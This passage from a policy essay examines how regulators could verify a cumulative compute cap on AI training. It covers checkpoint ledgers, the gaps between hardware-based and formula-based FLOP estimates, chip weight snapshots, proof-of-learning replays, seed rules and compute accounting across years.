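| 3 | Model A | 7e22 | 9.7e23 | Model C (code) |
| 4 | ? | 5e22 | ? | ? |

The fourth run is the smallest, but it is legal only if it starts from Model A, which brings the total to 9.5e23. Starting from Model B would bring the total to 1.01e24, and starting from Model C would bring it to 1.02e24. An auditor with perfect records of the fourth run's chips and hours would still need the second column to determine whether the run was legal.

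Existing proposals mostly omit the checkpoint from which a training run starts. Erben and colleagues list five things that companies should document for the EU: the computing capacity used in each phase, its efficiency, the method of estimating FLOP, the length of training and the model's architecture. None of these identifies the starting checkpoint. Dean and Larsen propose a more detailed company-wide log. For each research job, it would record the owner, chip type, time, code and datasets, with links to any further jobs that the job launched. When a company runs a finished model, the log would also record which model it is and whether its output is used in training. But the log has no model entry for research jobs, which include training, so a regulator would have to add the starting and resulting checkpoints.

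The ledger should also list pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, even if the cap adds them together. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 used less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet it had a far larger effect per FLOP. An evaluator who sees only the total could miss the stage that changed the model most.

### Two estimates of the same run

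A developer can calculate a run's FLOP from the model and data, with the formula 6 × N × D, or from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that training achieves, is typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. At 40 per cent, 1,000 H100s would need about 26 days, or 2.27 million seconds, for the first run in the example:

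1,000 × (990 × 10¹²) × (2.27 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

In practice the two methods don't agree exactly. Erben and colleagues show 23 pairs of estimates that differ by a factor of about 1.4, give or take 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

Some of the difference can come from what each method counts. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, which is a third more. Work that the developer discards after a fault also appears in the chip hours but not in the final token count. A cap has to specify whether such operations count.

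A 1.4-fold difference between two estimates could easily decide whether a run is legal. If the formula gives 9e23 for the example and the hardware method gives 1.26e24, only the first figure is below the cap. The annex to the study would use the harmonic mean, 1.05e24, while the geometric mean would be 1.06e24. The choice of average seldom matters, but it would if the estimates were 8.5e23 and 1.19e24. The harmonic mean would then be 9.92e23, just below the cap, and the geometric mean would be 1.006e24, just above it.

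Averaging the two estimates makes sense when each has its own random errors. It works less well for a ban, because a developer can lower the average by understating one estimate. Drafters could name one official method and use the other to look for discrepancies. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals fewer secrets.

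However, the hardware method may be less independent than it looks. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the speed at which the model processes tokens:

utilisation = (6 × N × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second).

If utilisation is calculated from the token count, the number of chips and their speed cancel out of the hardware formula, leaving 6 × N × D. A developer that understated its tokens would then get the same wrong answer from both methods, and an auditor might take the agreement as confirmation. The auditor therefore needs a measure of utilisation that doesn't depend on the token count. Erben and colleagues suggest making a third estimate from the electricity used in training, and asking cloud companies for the workload data they already collect for billing and performance monitoring. The cloud data gives only an upper limit on a customer's training compute,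 and is less useful when the AI company and the cloud company are the same firm.

Under one proposal, a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten in reported compute would count as evidence that a company has broken the reporting rules. That margin is far too wide for a cap, because a developer could train a model with 5e24 FLOP, report 9e23 and stay within it. Honest estimates seldom differ by more than a factor of two, so a larger gap should at least lead to an inspection.

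Unusual number formats create a bigger problem. BitNet, a type of model whose parameters take one bit each, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual six operations per parameter per token could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. At that rate, the first run in the example would count as 2.4e22 FLOP instead of 9e23. But they derive 0.16 from the energy each operation uses, and a low-energy addition is still an operation. A cap that accepted this conversion would let a developer train a one-bit model on about 38 times as much data.

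### How much compute Claude took

Kaplan said that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the same that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the year's models took less than 1e26 FLOP, and McCandlish added that some took considerably less.

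Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3e26 FLOP, but he has since told backslashN that several of them probably took less than 1e26. He explains the difference by changing his assumptions about the number format, how efficiently the chips run and the amount of data per parameter. Together, the new assumptions imply about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion. Anthropic's own records would show all of this, but an outsider has to infer it from clues such as the company's profit margins.

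If Nesov's new guess is right, a regulator that relied on the old one would have overstated those models' compute at least threefold. Under a 1e24 FLOP cap, an error that large could lead the regulator to ban a model trained with 3.4e23 FLOP. Occasionally a company corrects the public record. Anthropic told a writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

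Anthropic's new figure would not settle a dispute over a cumulative cap either. It includes post-training, but a second Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes it as the compute used in a single training. Neither report explains whether the figure includes earlier models. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue pre-training from older checkpoints, and that one of the Opus models may have learned partly from a larger model. If so, a Claude model's lineage could total more than 1e26 even though no single run did. An auditor could check this by tracing the starting checkpoints in the ledger.

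### Weight snapshots

A ledger is only useful if auditors can catch a false entry or a missing one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system that collects evidence from the chips themselves. A large model's parameters, also called weights, are spread over many chips during training, so each chip holds a piece of the model. The system would work in four steps:

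1. At random moments, built-in software on the chip briefly pauses it, copies its piece of the model to the developer's storage and saves a fingerprint of the copy where the developer can't change it.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of who owns which. They check each one's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
3. For each fingerprint, the developer produces the matching copy and a transcript of the training that led to it.
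4. Inspectors verify the transcript and check whether the training followed the rules.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer that knew when the next one was due could load a different model just beforehand. The chips also need physical inspection because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security, but can't easily hide the damage.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, since one snapshot from an illegal run is enough to reveal it. With monthly inspections, the number to examine each month is

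s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (n/C) × (1 − e^(−30f))).

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, C is the number of chips the developer owns, n is the number it used in the illegal training, and f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day. Shavit's calculations use p = 90 per cent and f = 0.1, or one snapshot per chip every ten days.

Snapshots from before a run reaches the per-run cap cannot prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. Shavit therefore offers a guarantee of detection only for runs of at least twice the cap. If a developer with 10,000 H100s ran to twice a cap of 1e24 FLOP, the second 1e24 FLOP would occupy at least 386 chips for a month, and inspectors would have to examine 62 chips a month to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the violation.

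A cumulative cap requires inspectors to find much smaller runs than a per-run cap does. If a model has already reached the cap, even 1e23 FLOP of further training is illegal. Every snapshot from that training is evidence, but the training needs only 39 chips for a month, so inspectors would have to examine 627 chips. Halving the size of the run roughly doubles the inspectors' work.

Worldwide, monitoring smaller training runs would take more inspectors. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of about 1e25 FLOP. That is slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. For runs of 1e24 FLOP, it would take about 2,300. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a run size below which governments can no longer enforce it. A cap that depends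 on finding small amounts of further training on old models will reach that point sooner than one that applies only to large runs.

Shavit's system does not yet exist, and in 2025 Erben and colleagues still described the technology as unavailable. By 2023, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and their built-in software has no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model. Until the software can easily tell the difference, some chips would have to be exempt from the system.

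### Replaying part of a run

The transcript in the third step contains the run's settings, its training data in order and a series of intermediate checkpoints. An inspector could test it by repeating the whole run, but that would double the compute used. Shavit instead adapts proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues designed for disputes over who trained a model. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the inspector trains the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the later one. Tiny hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the test allows a small distance between the result and the recorded checkpoint.

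An inspector may have to repeat a large share of a run to have a good chance of catching falsified data. Suppose the developer in the example saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and falsified the data for ten of the segments between them. If the inspector can always recognise a false segment by repeating it, checking 20 segments at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, but takes a fifth of the compute of the original run. Shavit expects companies to accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

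More frequent checkpoints reduce how much of the run an inspector must repeat, but they take more storage. If the run is divided into 10,000 short segments and a tenth are false, the inspector needs to repeat only 22, or about 0.2 per cent of the run. A checkpoint of a 30-billion-parameter model with its optimizer state takes about 360 gigabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter, so 100 of them take 36 terabytes and 10,000 take 3.6 petabytes. A regulator could let the developer delete most of these once the run had passed its audit, but would have to keep at least the fingerprints and the final total for as long as anyone might train from the resulting model.

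A transcript that passes is strong evidence of the training data but not yet proof. Researchers have found ways to construct false transcripts that pass Jia and colleagues' original test. Shavit's version is harder to secure because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to devote more resources to the forgery than to the training. However, the developer has to commit to a transcript before it knows which checks the inspectors will use, and inspectors can keep some checks secret.

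Developers could also commit to their data in advance by having the chip store a fingerprint of the settings and the ordered data at the start of a run. At that point the developer doesn't know what parameters the training will produce or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it can't choose false data to match the snapshot. This works for pre-training on a fixed dataset but not for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run. For that stage, a developer might commit to the problems and the scoring code beforehand and record fingerprints of the answers as the model produces them. These records would be weaker evidence, and reinforcement learning has been taking up a growing share of training compute.

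### Where a run began

A developer could evade a per-run cap by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit anticipates this and proposes requiring every run to start from random values that a known program generates from a short number, called a seed. The developer records the seed, and an inspector can regenerate the starting values and compare them with the first checkpoint, which would not match if the run had started from a trained model.

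Requiring every run to begin from a seed gives a per-run cap a clear definition of a run. All later training on the same parameters then counts as part of that run, so the cap limits the model's entire training and becomes a cumulative cap, at least for a single chain of training.

Taken literally, the seed rule would also forbid most fine-tuning by other companies. The hospital that downloads a finished model can't start from a seed, and repeating the original training would defeat the purpose of downloading it. A practical version would accept either a seed or a checkpoint whose fingerprint and compute total are already in the ledger. Accepting recorded checkpoints would allow ordinary fine-tuning and make the hospital's total easy to calculate. It would also prevent a developer from training a model in secret and then presenting it as the start of a new run, because the secret checkpoint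 would have no ledger entry.

Fingerprints are less useful once a file changes. Converting a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers leaves its behavior almost the same but gives the file a completely different fingerprint. The ledger therefore also needs an entry for each conversion, listing zero training FLOP, to link the new file to the earlier model.

### Comparing two models' parameters

When records don't show which model another was trained from, an auditor can look for signs of the connection in the parameters. Fine-tuning changes parameters only slightly, so each unit in a fine-tuned model's hidden layers still corresponds to the unit in the same position in the original. Units in the same position have no special resemblance if the two models began from different random values, because the order of units within a hidden layer is arbitrary.

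A statistical test can use this difference. The auditor measures how similar the two models' matching units are, then shuffles the order of the units in one model and measures again. If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely than a random one to give a high similarity, so the chance that it scores higher than all of 999 random orders is 1 in 1,000.

A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is low for a single comparison, but a regulator would make many. Checking 1,000 new models against 100 well-known older ones takes 100,000 comparisons, so about 100 unrelated pairs would look related. To expect fewer than one false alarm, the regulator would need a threshold below 1 in 100,000 and correspondingly more shuffles. Missed cases are harder to predict, because the resemblance can fade with further training. A developer can also reorder the model's units without changing its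 answers. A robust test would therefore have to search for the best match first, and the simple probability calculation would no longer apply.

A correct positive result shows only that two models are related, not which came first or how many FLOP separate them. The test would also miss distillation, since a student model can start from random values and learn from its teacher without sharing any parameters. Auditors can best use these tests to decide when to demand records. If a developer reports that a model started from a seed, but the test links it to a known model, the developer has to produce the transcript.

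### Accounting for chip time

Auditors can also start from the chips, rather than from a declared run, a snapshot or a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips have done, and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for an illegal run. Inspectors could repeat some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also restrict the data connections of chips reserved for serving customers, so that those chips can still do that work but can't be used efficiently in large training runs.

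The precision required is very high. Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform

10,000 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in a year. Suppose the operator can account for 99.5 per cent of this. The missing 0.5 per cent comes to about 6e23 FLOP, which is not enough for a 1e24 run. An auditor who looked at that year alone could conclude that nobody had used the missing time to break the cap. The next year's audit finds another 6e23 and reaches the same conclusion. Together the two years leave 1.25e24 FLOP unexplained, enough to train a model above the cap if the developer saved a checkpoint in the first year and resumed from it in the second.

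A cumulative cap therefore needs accounts that carry the unexplained compute forward from year to year. The table shows how soon it could reach 1e24:

| Share of compute unexplained | FLOP unexplained each year | Time to reach 1e24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1.25e23 | 8 years |
| 0.5 per cent | 6.2e23 | 19 months |
| 1 per cent | 1.25e24 | 10 months |
| 6 per cent | 7.5e24 | 7 weeks |

The last row uses an error rate from Dean and Larsen, who argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error in their company-wide accounts to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This figure concerns how companies divide compute between kinds of work, so it isn't directly comparable to missing chip time, but it does suggest that 99.5 per cent would be an ambitious target. An error of 6 per cent is tolerable when the rule limits the share of compute that a company spends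 on research, but it is several times the whole allowance under a cap of 1e24.

Most unexplained chip time would have an innocent cause. Chips break down, wait for repairs or sit idle between jobs, and idle minutes scattered over thousands of chips are of little use for training. But the table is too optimistic in assuming that a secret model is trained from scratch. If the developer secretly continues training the 9e23 model from the running example, it needs only 1e23 more FLOP to pass the cap. With 0.5 per cent of chip time unexplained, that takes 58 days.

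Auditors also need accurate utilisation figures, because hours alone do not determine how much compute was used. If the operator reports 40 per cent utilisation but achieves 42, the reported annual total will be about 6e24 FLOP too low, even if every hour is recorded. Detecting this would require detailed measurements from the chips, which are hard to collect at scale. Erben and colleagues note that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and suggest that regulators accept averages instead of individual logs. Averages are adequate for the EU's purposes, but they could easily conceal a discrepancy of half a per cent.

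Scher and Thiergart warn that undeclared training spread across many sites would be harder to detect, so inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Over a long pause, the unexplained total will exceed the cap even with careful accounts. At 0.5 per cent, it reaches 6e24 FLOP after ten years. An auditor can reduce it using later evidence, such as repair records for a rack of chips that was switched off, but can't bring it to zero. The regulator could then use the accounts to decide where to look, but not to prove compliance, and would have to rely more on snapshots, whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Both methods suit a cumulative cap well, because an engineer who loaded an undeclared checkpoint knows where it came from, even if the chip records for that year are gone.

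### Missing histories and bought models

Many models that exist at the start of a pause would have no record of the compute used to train them. Their developers may have deleted the logs or gone out of business, or may be in a country that hasn't joined the pause. The regulator then has to estimate how much compute each model has already used. For a model with published parameters, the architecture gives the parameter count (N), but the number of training tokens (D) may be a guess. Erben and colleagues mention that a regulator could also estimate compute from test scores, since models with more pre-training compute tend to score higher. That estimate becomes less accurate as training methods improve, because an efficiently trained model would appear to have used more compute than it did. The public's error about Claude was also an overestimate.

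A simpler rule would treat any model without adequate records as already at the cap and give it only the small fixed allowance that other old models receive. Developers with good records would have a reason to disclose them, since a documented total well below the cap would let them use more compute. The rule would be harsh on someone who has downloaded a small model whose developer published nothing, so the regulator could exempt models that are obviously too small to have come near the cap.

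For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a public register could list each release's fingerprint and lineage total. The hospital in the earlier example would look up its model, add its own 1.8e19 FLOP and keep a note. Auditing every such user would be unreasonable, so small additions should be exempt from reporting. The exemption should cover total additions since the last registered checkpoint, because if it applied to each run below 1e20 FLOP, for example, a chain of 1,000 exempt runs could add nearly 1e23 FLOP to a model unreported. Each user would pass on the running total with the model, and whoever took it past the limit would have to register the result.

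A company that buys a model would need its ledger as well as its parameters. The seller may not want to hand over its data and code, and the buyer doesn't need them to calculate how much more compute the cap allows. An auditor could issue a certificate with the model's fingerprint, its lineage total and the date. If the total later proved false, the seller should be liable, because the buyer had no way to check it. The regulator should also hold a sealed copy of the ledger, so that the history survives if the seller goes bankrupt.

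### Trade secrets

A full ledger would be very valuable to a competitor because it would reveal the size of each model, the data the developer chose and the training methods that worked. IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even a rough upper figure for Claude was a competitive disadvantage, although he considered the question too important to keep secret. Requiring developers to publish everything would also spread the efficient training methods that a pause may be meant to contain.

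Auditors can verify much about a training run without obtaining the developer's secrets. In Shavit's design, the developer first hands over only fingerprints of its training transcripts. It later loads the real data and checkpoints into a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. Software there confirms that the files match the fingerprints, repeats chosen segments of the training and reports whether they passed, so inspectors never see the data. However, Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that rival governments would both trust "a tall order", and most of the methods they review need years of further research.

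Within one country, auditors could work inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators with that access could trace a model's checkpoints back through the company's files and publish only the total compute used. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust such evaluators' reports on the other's companies, so an international cap would still need evidence that each side can check for itself.
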